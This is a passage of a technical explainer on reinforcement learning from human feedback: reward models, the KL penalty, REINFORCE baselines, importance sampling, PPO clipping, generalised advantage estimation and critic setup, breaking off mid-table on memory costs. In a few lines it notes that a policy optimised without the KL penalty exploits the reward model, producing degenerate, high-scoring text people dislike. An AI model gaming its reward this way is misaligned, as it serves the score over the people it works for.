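# Bandit and policy-gradient methods for preference fine-tuning of language models

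## The completion as a single action, and the gradient estimators built on it

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. By then the model has learned from a lot of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and usually also from worked examples of how to answer a request. Neither kind of text shows which of two fluent answers people would prefer. Preference fine-tuning adds this information by having people compare answers, representing their judgements as numerical scores, and training the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that learns from rewards instead of from correct answers.

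A language model normally receives a reward only after it finishes a completion, which may be several hundred tokens long, and the reward doesn't show which tokens contributed to it. One can treat the whole completion as a single action with a single reward, or treat each token as a separate action and try to estimate its contribution. Many of the algorithms in use derive from the 1992 REINFORCE formula, which works for both approaches.

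Here x is a prompt and y is a completion, the full text that the model writes in response. The policy π is the language model treated as a probability distribution, so π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y.

### From comparisons to a reward

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, credit Ziegler and colleagues with the original pipeline for language models. It starts with supervised fine-tuning on prompts with (typically) human-written answers. Annotators then read pairs of completions to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, y⁺, over the other, y⁻. From these pairs a second network, the reward model, learns to give any completion a single score r(x, y), by minimising

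−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. The loss falls as the preferred completion's score rises above the other's. Only the difference between the two scores enters, so one could add 10 to every score for one prompt and subtract 3 from every score for another without changing the loss at all. The comparisons leave the zero point of the scale undetermined, separately for each prompt.

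In the last stage the language model writes completions, the reward model scores them, and training changes the policy so as to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here E is the average over prompts from a dataset and completions from the policy. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from it: it is the average, over the policy's own completions, of the log of the ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). Since both terms are averages over the same completions, they fold into one number per completion, the KL-shaped reward:

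R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

A completion that the policy has made twice as likely as it was under the reference policy thus loses β log 2, or about 0.69β, from its score. The penalty matters because the reward model is only a learned approximation of human judgement. Ahmadian and colleagues report that optimising the score without the penalty makes the text less coherent, and Lambert, in *Lecture 3* of his course on the subject, describes the usual failure as high-scoring output that is degenerate or repetitive. When the reward comes from a checker instead, such as one that tests for a correct final answer or runs the code's tests, the policy has less to exploit, and practitioners often shrink the penalty or drop it. The policy-gradient algorithms are the same in both cases, but a finding about one kind of reward may not hold for the other.

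Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. Its loss has the shape of the reward model's loss, with β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] in place of the score:

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

A step that lowers this loss raises the log-probability of the preferred completion and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the policy misorders the pair more badly relative to the reference policy. Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, a theoretical preprint without experiments, interprets this as a policy gradient in which the preferred completion has reward +1 and the rejected one −1. This is algebraically correct up to the weighting factor. But DPO takes its pairs from a fixed dataset, whereas the estimators below sample completions from a policy and score them, and most of their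 difficulties come from the sampling.

### One action or many

In a contextual bandit problem, the learner sees a context, takes one action and receives one reward, but never finds out what another action would have earned. The next context is unrelated to the last. Preference fine-tuning fits this description if we treat the prompt as the context and the entire completion as the action.

The token-level formulation treats each token as a separate action. At step t, the state s_t is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token y_t, and appending that token gives the next state. The reward model's score is given at the last token. The KL penalty is the log of a product, so it splits into a sum with one term per token.

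| | Completion as one action | Token by token |
|---|---|---|
| State | the prompt x | the prompt plus the tokens so far, s_t |
| Action | the whole completion y | the next token y_t |
| What follows the action | the reward, and then an unrelated prompt | a longer partial text, until the completion ends |
| Reward | R(x, y), once | a KL charge at each token, and the score at the last |
| What a baseline may depend on | the prompt | the prompt and the tokens so far |
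| Correction for old data | one ratio per completion | one ratio per token |

The single-action view is older than RLHF for large language models. It came into text generation through machine translation, where it was attractive because someone who can read both languages can rate a translation much faster than produce one. In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) extended earlier work on linear models by Sokolov and colleagues to neural translation. They trained a French-to-English system on European Parliament proceedings, then adapted it to news commentary and to TED talks without showing it any reference translations. For each sentence in this second phase, the system sampled one translation, received one score, and made one update. The experimenters simulated the scores with BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap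 with a reference translation, which is much more consistent than a human rater. Quality rose by 4.08 BLEU points on the news commentary and by 5.89 on the talks, which are large gains for a system that receives only one score per sentence.

The same paper also contains a forerunner of learning from comparisons. The system produced two translations, and the feedback was a judgement between them. The system sampled one randomly chosen word of the second translation from a distribution that ranks the candidate words in reverse order. It did this for only one word because reversing the order for every word had produced text that was neither fluent nor related to the source.

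Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, studied how a translation system learns when raters are inconsistent. They too simulated the ratings from BLEU, but made them coarse, noisy and skewed. They fitted the noise to human evaluations of 7,200 sentences, in which an individual rater could easily give anything from 20 to 80 to a translation whose average rating was 50 out of 100. The system still improved on its pre-trained starting point, and under realistic noise it did not do significantly worse than with clean scores.

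They posed the problem as a bandit but solved it word by word because the action space was so large. For a sentence of twenty tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^94 possible translations, and the learner tries only one. A method that learns only from the actions it has tried looks hopeless at that scale, so they wanted a second network that could generalise from partial translations it had seen to unseen ones.

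Ahmadian and colleagues, who revived the single-action view for large language models, think that figure is misleading in this setting because it counts every completion the model could write. After pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, a few tokens hold nearly all the probability at each step, so only a tiny fraction of those completions are at all likely. They attribute the earlier reports that simple estimators fail on text to the use of models with random or weak starting points. Kreutzer and colleagues' result is consistent with this explanation, since they also started from a pre-trained model.

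### The REINFORCE gradient

For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is a sum over all possible completions:

J = Σ_y π(y | x) R(x, y)

Training needs its gradient ∇J, the direction in the space of the model's parameters in which J rises fastest. Suppose for the moment that R does not itself depend on the parameters. Then

∇J = Σ_y ∇π(y | x) R(x, y)

and with 10^94 terms nobody will compute that directly. Nor can one estimate it by sampling as it stands, because ∇π is not a probability distribution and there is nothing to sample from. The way out is the chain rule for the logarithm, ∇log π = ∇π/π, which rearranges to ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting,

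∇J = Σ_y π(y | x) R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) = E[ R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) ]

The sum is now an average over the policy's own completions. To estimate it, one samples a completion, scores it, computes the gradient of its log-probability with any language-model library, and multiplies that gradient by the score. Moving the parameters along the gradient of the log-probability makes the completion more likely. The size of the reward sets how far to move, and a negative reward reverses the direction. The procedure doesn't differentiate the reward, so the score can come from a neural network, an automatic checker or a person's star rating.

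The KL-shaped reward depends on the parameters because it contains log π. Differentiating it adds the term −β E[∇log π(y | x)] to the gradient. This term is zero, as shown next, so the formula still holds.

*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced this family of estimators under the name REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the learning rate, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a number called the baseline, and the characteristic eligibility is ∇log π.

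The bias of a gradient estimator is the difference between its average over many samples and the true gradient, and its variance is the spread of individual samples around that average. REINFORCE is unbiased even with a single completion per prompt, but its variance can be very large. When it is, training either needs many samples for each step or takes many steps in the wrong direction.

### Why a baseline does no harm, and how much good it can do

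A baseline b(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the sampled completion changes the estimator to (R(x, y) − b(x)) ∇log π(y | x). The change in its average is −b(x) times

E[ ∇log π(y | x) ] = Σ_y π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = Σ_y ∇π(y | x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all completions add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over completions sampled from the model. Subtracting any baseline that depends only on the prompt therefore leaves the estimator unbiased. Williams proved this for his whole class of algorithms.

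Williams required that the baseline be computed without the current output or the current reward, a condition that is easy to violate slightly. Kreutzer and colleagues subtract the running average of all scores so far, and in their printed formula the average over k rounds includes round k itself. This multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/k. After a thousand rounds, the effect is the same as lowering the learning rate by 0.1%, which no one would notice, but the same mistake in an average over four completions would reduce the expected gradient by a quarter.

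The benefit of a baseline is easiest to see with two completions. Suppose the policy gives each probability 0.5, the first scores 1 and the second 0, and the only parameter is the log-odds of the first, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to this parameter is 1 − p = 0.5 when the policy picks the first completion and −p = −0.5 when it picks the second. The true gradient of the expected score is p(1 − p) = 0.25.

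| Scores | Baseline | Estimate if first | Estimate if second | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | none | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 11 and 10 | none | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 | 27.5625 |
| 11 and 10 | 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

With the baseline at 0.5, either sample gives the exact gradient. Adding 10 to both scores does not change which completion is better or by how much, but without a baseline it raises the variance to about 27.6. One would then have to average 441 samples to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. Half of all single-sample updates push hard towards the worse completion, because its score of 10 is positive. Williams described learning with always-positive rewards and no baseline as a biased random walk, with some chance of settling permanently on the inferior choice.

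Offsets like the added 10 should be expected in practice, because the reward model's loss leaves the zero point of each prompt's scores undetermined, and they will differ between prompts. A single running average over all prompts takes little computation, and Ahmadian and colleagues call it a strong choice among baselines without parameters of their own, but it removes only the part of the offset that the prompts share. If one prompt has scores 11 and 10 and another has scores 1 and 0, subtracting the common mean of 5.5 from all four leaves the gradient estimate with a variance of 6.25 on each prompt. A baseline fitted to each prompt would reduce that variance to zero, but fitting one requires either a trained network or further completions of the same prompt, as in leave-one-out baselines.

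The expected reward is the best baseline in the example only because the two completions are equally likely. Williams pointed out that the baseline that minimizes variance is generally a different quantity, which is harder to estimate. For a single parameter, it is the average reward weighted by the square of ∇log π, so completions with a large gradient count for more. If the policy in the example instead picks the better completion with probability 0.9, the expected reward is 0.9, but the best baseline is 0.1, which again reduces the variance to zero. Using the expected reward, the textbook baseline, gives a variance of 0.0576, which is 64 times the variance of 0.0009 with no baseline.

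The advantage of the minimum-variance baseline over the expected reward should not be overstated. With scores of 11 and 10 in the same example, using no baseline gives a variance of about 9.2, while the expected reward still gives 0.0576. Subtracting the expected reward protects against an offset of unknown size, which is the main danger in practice. Williams cites simulations by Dayan in which the minimum-variance baseline converged only slightly faster than the mean. Kreutzer and colleagues approach the same question through control variates, a general technique for reducing noise in a quantity by subtracting a correlated one whose average is known. The best multiple to subtract is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the quantity subtracted (their printed formula has the other variance in the denominator). When the quantity subtracted is ∇log π, this gives the weighted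 average again.

### The two formulations have the same expected gradient

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log π(y | x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | s_t)

Multiply the gradient of both sides by the reward:

R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) = Σ_t R(x, y) ∇log π(y_t | s_t)

The left side is REINFORCE for a bandit whose action is the whole completion. The right side is REINFORCE for a sequence of token-level actions, each of which receives the full final reward. If the reward comes only at the end and there is no discounting, the return from each token onward equals the final reward, so the two estimators are equal on every sample. The code for both sums the tokens' log-probabilities and multiplies the sum by the reward.

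The KL penalty complicates this slightly. Token-level implementations usually apply the penalty at each token and weight each token only by the rewards that come after it, because a token cannot affect earlier rewards. For a given completion, the resulting gradient estimate differs from the single-action estimate. But the omitted penalties depend only on s_t, the text before the token, so omitting them is equivalent to subtracting a state-dependent baseline, which leaves the average estimate unchanged.

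Discounting would break the equality. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, the first token of a 500-token completion would receive less than 1% of the final reward. Practitioners therefore mostly set the factor to 1.

Williams had already proved the essential result for what he called episodic tasks, in which a network acts over many time steps and receives one reward at the end. His second theorem establishes that the reward times the sum of the per-step gradients follows the true gradient on average. He added that the method was especially slow, which did not surprise him, since it spreads credit or blame evenly over all the earlier steps. That is still the standard complaint about the method. If a completion has one brilliant sentence and nine dull ones, the same reward weights the gradient of every token.

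Cai draws a stronger conclusion from the equivalence, that RLHF is a bandit problem and that the token-level description is a source of misconception. He is right that the answer to one prompt has no influence on which prompt comes next, but within a completion, the choice of each token determines the next state. He overlooks this in his derivation when he drops the average over earlier tokens on the ground that appending a token is deterministic, because the token appended is still random. The two gradients are nevertheless equal, by the factorisation above, but their equality is no reason to prefer either description of the problem.

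### Where the formulations part

The token-level view allows a wider choice of baselines. The proof that a baseline adds no bias to the gradient estimate holds for each token separately, so the baseline at token t may depend on everything before it. Suppose a completion has two tokens. The first is A or B and the second is C or D, all with even chances, and the score is 1 if the first token is A and 0 otherwise. If the first token sampled is A, a prompt-only baseline of 0.5 gives a centred reward of 0.5 whatever comes next. The gradient for the log-odds of C over D is then +0.25 if the second token is C and −0.25 if it is D, which is pure noise because the second token doesn't affect the score. A baseline that takes account of the A would be 1, so the centred reward would be 0 and the second token would receive no update.

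Such baselines require a prediction of the expected reward from any partial completion, which usually comes from a critic, or value network, a second network trained to make that prediction. Nguyen and colleagues trained their critic to minimise, at every position in the translation, the squared difference between its prediction and the translation's final rating. They then weighted each word by the final rating minus the critic's prediction just before that word. Because the critic is only a baseline, even large errors in its predictions do not bias the gradient. They had first tried a critic that predicted a value for every possible next word and supplied the reward signal itself, but they could not get reasonable results from it. One explanation they give is that such critics often overestimate the value of words the policy rarely tries.

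Something similar can happen whenever the critic's prediction replaces observed reward, which is called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping lowers the variance further, because a prediction varies less than a single outcome, but the critic's errors then affect the average. In the two-token example, suppose the first token is weighted by how much the critic's prediction changes after that token. If the critic is still untrained and predicts 0.5 everywhere, the change is zero, and the one token that decides the score receives no update. Generalised advantage estimation, the method normally used with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), has a parameter that sets the balance between observed and bootstrapped reward.

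Ahmadian and colleagues argue that bootstrapping in RLHF adds bias for little benefit, because much of the probability is on a few tokens and the variance it would reduce is already small. The argument depends on how small the variance is in practice, and it should weaken as completions get longer and have more points at which they can diverge.

### Completions from another policy

Everything so far assumes that the completions come from the current policy. Often they do not. Writing them is expensive, so a trainer may want several updates from one batch, and after the first update the batch is already out of date. Or the completions may come from a different model altogether. Let μ be the behaviour policy, the one that actually produced the data. For any quantity f(y),

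E_{y∼π}[ f(y) ] = Σ_y μ(y | x) · [π(y | x)/μ(y | x)] · f(y) = E_{y∼μ}[ (π(y | x)/μ(y | x)) f(y) ]

This is importance sampling, and the factor π(y | x)/μ(y | x) is the importance ratio. It gives more weight to completions that are more likely under the current policy than under the old one, and less to the others. The identity requires μ to give some probability to every completion that π can produce, because reweighting cannot account for completions that μ never samples.

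In the earlier example of two completions with scores 1 and 0, suppose the data come from a policy that chose each with probability 0.5, while the current policy picks the first with probability 0.9. The ratios are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The average score over the old data is 0.5. Weighting by the ratios changes it to 0.5 × 1.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0 = 0.9, which is the expected score under the current policy. The gradient estimate uses (R − b) ∇log π in place of f. The true gradient is 0.09. With a baseline of 0.5, the average estimate over the old data is 0.25 without the ratios and 0.09 with them.

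When off-policy data is used without ratios, the baseline contributes to the error in the gradient estimate. A baseline leaves the average estimate unchanged only if ∇log π averages to zero, as it does over samples from π itself. Over the old data, ∇log π averages −0.4, so changing the baseline changes the average estimate.

If the completion is a single action, it has one importance ratio, the product of the ratios of all its tokens, and the variance of this product tends to grow with length. Token-level methods such as PPO use a separate ratio for each token. These ratios have much lower variance, but they don't correct for the fact that the text before each token also came from the old policy.

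The behaviour policy and the reference policy are easy to confuse because both are earlier versions of the same model. Lambert distinguishes them by their purpose. The behaviour policy, which changes with every new batch, is used in the importance ratio. Without that ratio, a trainer is limited to one gradient step per batch. The reference policy stays fixed and is used in the KL penalty. Without that penalty, the policy may learn to produce outputs that score well under the reward model but that people don't like.

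## PPO with a learned value network

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adds to REINFORCE a critic, which supplies a baseline at every token, and a clipped importance ratio, which lets the trainer take several updates from one batch of completions. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested the algorithm on simulated robots and Atari games. Three papers from OpenAI then applied it to preference fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) concentrated on summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the method on requests of all kinds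 from OpenAI's customers and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

| | GPT-2 (2019) | Reddit summaries (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy size, in parameters | 774 million | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion |
| Critic | shares the policy's network | separate, as large as the policy | separate, always 6 billion |
| Completions in a full run | 2 million | 1 million | 256,000 |
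| Completions per batch | 512 or 1,024 | 256 or 512 | 512 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| KL coefficient β | fixed or adaptive | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Discount factor γ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| λ | library default | 0.95 | not stated |

In the main experiments of all three papers, the reward came from a model trained on human comparisons, and people judged the results. Labellers preferred the summaries of Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. The trained models also wrote longer summaries, which explains about a third of their lead over supervised learning at 6.7 billion parameters. Labellers preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which has over a hundred times as many parameters. Because these comparisons are with supervised and prompted models, they are good evidence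 for training on a preference reward but don't show how much of the gain depends on the critic.

### A bandit environment with a token-level learner

Ouyang and colleagues describe their environment as a bandit that presents a random customer prompt, receives a response, returns a reward and ends the episode. But they also add a KL penalty at each token and a value function, which belong to the token-level formulation.

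The bandit and token-level descriptions are compatible. "Bandit" describes the model's interaction with the outside world, in which it receives no new information while it writes and gets a single score. The token-level description covers how the optimiser breaks the completion into steps. Ouyang and colleagues' objective is the expected KL-shaped reward of the whole completion, and the per-token penalties add up to the penalty in that formula. Stiennon and colleagues describe the token-level view more explicitly. They treat each token as a time step, the reward model scores only entire summaries, and the episode ends when the policy writes its end-of-text token. Among later papers, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) presents the problem as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to a new state, while *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) switches between the two views.

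Treating the whole completion as one action or each token as an action would give the same expected gradient if PPO weighted each token by all the reward still to come, minus a baseline. But in practice PPO replaces part of the observed reward with the critic's predictions, to a degree set by the parameter λ, and clips importance ratios one token at a time. If the completion were a single action, λ would have no effect, because there would be no later state for the critic to evaluate, and there would be only one ratio to clip. InstructGPT therefore applies a token-level gradient estimator to a bandit problem.

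### One training step

Each step of InstructGPT's training begins with 512 prompts. The policy generates a completion for each prompt, and the trainer stores the probability the policy assigned to each token it chose. This version of the policy is π_old, the behaviour policy for the updates that follow. The reward model then assigns one score to each prompt-completion pair, and the reference policy computes its own probability for each of the same tokens.

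From these numbers the trainer assigns a reward to every token:

r_t = −β log[ π_old(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t) ]

and adds the score r(x, y) to the reward of the last token. With β = 0.02, a token to which the policy gives probability 0.3 and the reference policy 0.2 costs 0.02 × log 1.5, or about 0.008. If the two probabilities were the other way round, the token would earn 0.008. Single tokens can therefore bring in a small bonus, although the average charge over the policy's own choices is never negative.

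The right β is hard to choose in advance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences from the reference policy, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore set a target KL divergence and adjusted β during training, raising it when the divergence was too large and lowering it when the divergence was too small, by at most 2% per adjustment.

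The critic reads the same text and outputs a prediction V(s_t) before each token. It predicts the return after KL penalties, which is the final score minus the penalties still to come (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The trainer combines the predictions and rewards into an advantage for each token, then holds the advantages fixed while it updates the two networks.

The policy's update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones, subject to clipping. The critic's update reduces the squared difference between its prediction and a target. The simplest target is the sum of the rewards that followed. The usual alternative is the estimated advantage plus the old prediction, which varies less from sample to sample but carries some of the critic's errors into its training data. Many implementations also limit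 how far the critic's prediction can move on each batch. In the PPO pseudocode in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, the critic's loss is the larger of the new prediction's squared error and its squared error after being clipped to within η of the old prediction. Once the prediction has moved by η towards its target, the gradient is zero and the prediction stops moving until the next batch.

Ouyang and colleagues randomly split the 512 completions into eight mini-batches of 64, make one update on each, and discard the batch. The 256,000 completions take 500 such rounds. There are only about 31,000 distinct prompts, so the policy generates roughly eight completions for each.

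For their main models, they added gradients from ordinary pre-training text to the PPO updates, because PPO alone had lowered scores on public benchmarks for tasks such as reading comprehension and translation. They also tested a stronger KL penalty by itself. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even β = 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, did not fully restore the benchmark scores, and it reduced the reward considerably.

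### Generalised advantage estimation

A token's advantage is the expected reward after writing it minus the expected reward before. The trainer knows neither expectation. It has one observed outcome and a series of predictions, and it can combine them in many ways. The building block is the change in the prediction across one token, plus whatever reward the token itself brought:

δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

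where V is zero once the completion has ended. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, add up these changes with weights that shrink geometrically:

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ) δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

The sum runs to the last token, and λ lies between 0 and 1. All three OpenAI papers set γ = 1. In that case, λ = 0 leaves only δ_t. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the sum of the rewards that followed minus V(s_t), which is the estimate used by REINFORCE with a baseline for each token.

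For example, a four-token completion might receive a final score of 1, and the critic might predict 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 before the four tokens. If we ignore the KL penalties, the changes δ are 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

| Token | Prediction before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
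| 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.36 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The advantages are easiest to compute backward from the last token. At λ = 0.95, the fourth token's advantage is 0.2, the third's is 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.59, the second's is −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.59 ≈ 0.36, and the first's is 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.36 ≈ 0.44.

The second token's advantage is negative when λ is below about 0.41, so training makes the token less likely, and positive when λ is above that, so training makes it more likely. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the predictions before and after the token, which fell from 0.6 to 0.4. At λ = 1, it ignores the prediction after the token and uses the final score, which is 0.4 higher than the prediction before the token.

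Which estimate is better depends on whether the prediction of 0.4 is accurate. Suppose every completion scores 0 or 1, the correct value before the second token is 0.6, and the policy scores 1 with probability p after generating this token. The token's true advantage is then p − 0.6.

If p = 0.4, the critic's estimate is correct. The token's true advantage is −0.2, so it was a poor choice, and this completion did well by luck. At λ = 0 the advantage estimate is always −0.2. At λ = 1 it is 0.4 in 40% of samples and −0.6 in the rest, so its mean is also −0.2 but its standard deviation is about 0.49. Bootstrapping removes this noise here without adding bias.

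If p = 0.7, the critic is wrong and the token was a good choice, with a true advantage of 0.1. At λ = 1 the estimates are still noisy, but they average 0.1. At λ = 0 the estimate is still −0.2 every time, so training makes a good token less likely, and collecting more completions doesn't help unless the critic's prediction changes. This error is called bootstrap bias. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than variance because more data reduces variance, but a biased gradient can lead training to a solution that is not even a local optimum. They also point out that a λ below 1 adds bias only if the critic is inaccurate, while a discount factor below 1 adds bias even with a perfect critic.

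The prediction of 0.6 is harmless in this respect, because it comes before the token and acts only as a baseline.

With λ set to 0.95, the critic has only a small influence on the estimates for four tokens. The second token's 0.36 is a weighted average of three estimates. The estimate that stops at the next prediction, −0.2, has a weight of 5%; the one that stops one prediction later, 0.2, has 4.75%; and the one that uses the final score, 0.4, has the remaining 90.25%. But the weight on the final score shrinks by a factor of 0.95 with every further token. For the first token of a 40-token summary, about the length that Stiennon and colleagues trained on, the observed score has a weight of 0.95³⁹, or 14%, and the critic's predictions have the other 86%. For the first token of a 200-token answer, the score's weight is about 0.004%. The training signal for the early part of a long answer therefore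 comes almost entirely from the critic, and much of the later work on long completions tries to fix this weakness.

Stiennon and colleagues' choice of 0.95 for λ relies on their critic being fairly accurate from the first few words of a summary. In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues, who doubted that RLHF needs bootstrapping, tested the choice of λ and the use of clipping.

### Clipping and the reuse of a batch

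Sampling is slow because the policy has to write its tokens one after another, whereas a gradient update can process all the tokens of a finished completion at once. PPO therefore makes several updates from each batch. To correct for the policy's drift away from π_old, it uses an importance ratio for each token:

ρ_t = π(y_t | s_t) / π_old(y_t | s_t)

The uncorrected approach is to keep following the REINFORCE gradient on the old batch. Schulman and colleagues report in the PPO paper that this often leads to destructively large changes in the policy. The ratio alone does not prevent them. If an objective consists of ρ_t Â_t, one can always increase it by raising ρ_t further wherever the advantage is positive, although the single sample behind that advantage says less and less about a policy that has moved far away. An earlier algorithm, trust region policy optimisation, put a hard limit on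 the KL divergence between the old and new policies, at the price of a more complicated optimisation method. PPO gets a similar effect by changing the objective, which is the average over tokens of

min( ρ_t Â_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t )

The clip function replaces a ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε, and one above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. Ouyang and colleagues set ε to 0.2. Before the first update every ratio is exactly 1, and the gradient of the objective is the sum of Â_t ∇log π(y_t | s_t), the ordinary policy gradient. The effect of later updates depends on the sign of the advantage:

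| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | raise the probability | raise the probability | no update |
| Negative advantage | no update | lower the probability | lower the probability |

Suppose π_old gave a token probability 0.10. The token's gradient pushes the probability up if its advantage is positive and down if it is negative, and becomes zero once the probability reaches 0.12 or 0.08, respectively. In the other two cases in the table, the probability has moved the wrong way, falling below 0.08 despite a positive advantage or rising above 0.12 despite a negative one, perhaps because updates for other tokens changed the same parameters. The minimum is then the unclipped term, whose gradient pushes the probability back.

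Clipping removes the incentive to raise the ratio past 1.2, but a single large step can still overshoot that limit, and updates for other tokens can raise the ratio further. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to a trust region constraint. The limit is also relative to the old probability. A token at 0.001 reaches it when its probability rises to 0.0012. A token at 0.9 can never reach it, because its probability would have to exceed 1. For a language model that is nearly certain of most of its tokens, the upper limit will therefore mostly affect the unlikely ones.

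The evidence for clipping in the PPO paper comes from seven simulated robotics tasks. Schulman and colleagues trained small networks, with two layers of 64 units, and scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with 0.76 for ε = 0.1, 0.70 for ε = 0.3, and 0.74 for the best of several KL penalties. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than random, because training failed badly on one task. These networks started from random weights and received dense feedback on their movements. A pre-trained language model that takes small steps and has a KL penalty keeping it near the reference policy may be much less likely to collapse this way.

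The number of passes over each batch fell between the earlier papers and InstructGPT. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes with one update each, so three of every four updates used data from an older policy. InstructGPT made a single pass of eight updates, and only the first used completions from the current policy. The importance ratio is therefore still needed to correct for the change in policy, though the correction is much smaller than it would be after four passes of eight updates.

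### How the critic starts out

The critic must understand text and output a single number. A reward model already does both, so Stiennon and colleagues initialised the critic with the reward model's weights, as did Ouyang and colleagues. The critic's outputs therefore also start at the right scale, including any offset the reward model gives to a particular prompt. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes a widely used training framework, calls this a stable starting point, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* follows the same practice.

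The reward model, however, was trained only to score finished completions, while the critic must take a fragment such as "The author is worried that" and predict the average score across the policy's possible continuations. The reward model may well give half a sentence a low score because it is unfinished, even if the policy would go on to finish it well. The critic's predictions should therefore be worst near the beginning of a completion and improve towards the end, where there is little left to predict. At a low λ, a critic that undervalues unfinished sentences would give much of the credit for a good answer to the token that completes the sentence.

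The critic's target also changes during training. At the first step the policy is identical to the reference policy, so all the KL penalties are zero. As training proceeds, the penalties grow, and the expected score from any given fragment changes because the policy now continues it differently. The critic must learn these changes from the same batches that train the policy, while the policy update uses advantages computed from the critic's current predictions. Lambert notes that researchers still have not established best practice for training a value function from a language model.

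An early question was whether the critic should be a separate network. Ziegler and colleagues used one network for both the policy and the critic, which saves memory. Stiennon and colleagues compared the two designs and got clearly higher reward with separate networks. They attribute this to the critic's early updates partly destroying what the policy learned in pre-training when the two share a network. Part of the advantage may instead come from better initialization, because only a separate critic can start as a copy of the reward model.

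Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss than smaller ones, but were less stable to train, which made them less suitable as starting points for a critic. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model and critic for every policy, including the largest, and in preliminary experiments the resulting policies were equally strong. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) showed that the pipeline does not depend on OpenAI's own models by reproducing the summarisation work on Pythia, a family of openly available models.

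### The memory bill

PPO with a separate critic needs four models: the policy, the critic, the reference policy and the reward model. Training changes only the first two, and they take up most of the memory. InstructGPT's models used 16-bit weights with 32-bit master copies, and the Adam optimiser, which keeps two running averages for each parameter. If the gradients are also 16-bit and the averages 32-bit, a model in training takes 2 bytes per parameter for the weights, 2 for the gradients, 4 for the master copy and 8 for the averages, or 16 in all. A frozen model needs only the 2 bytes for its weights. If all four models have 7 billion parameters, the count is:

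| Model | In training? | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
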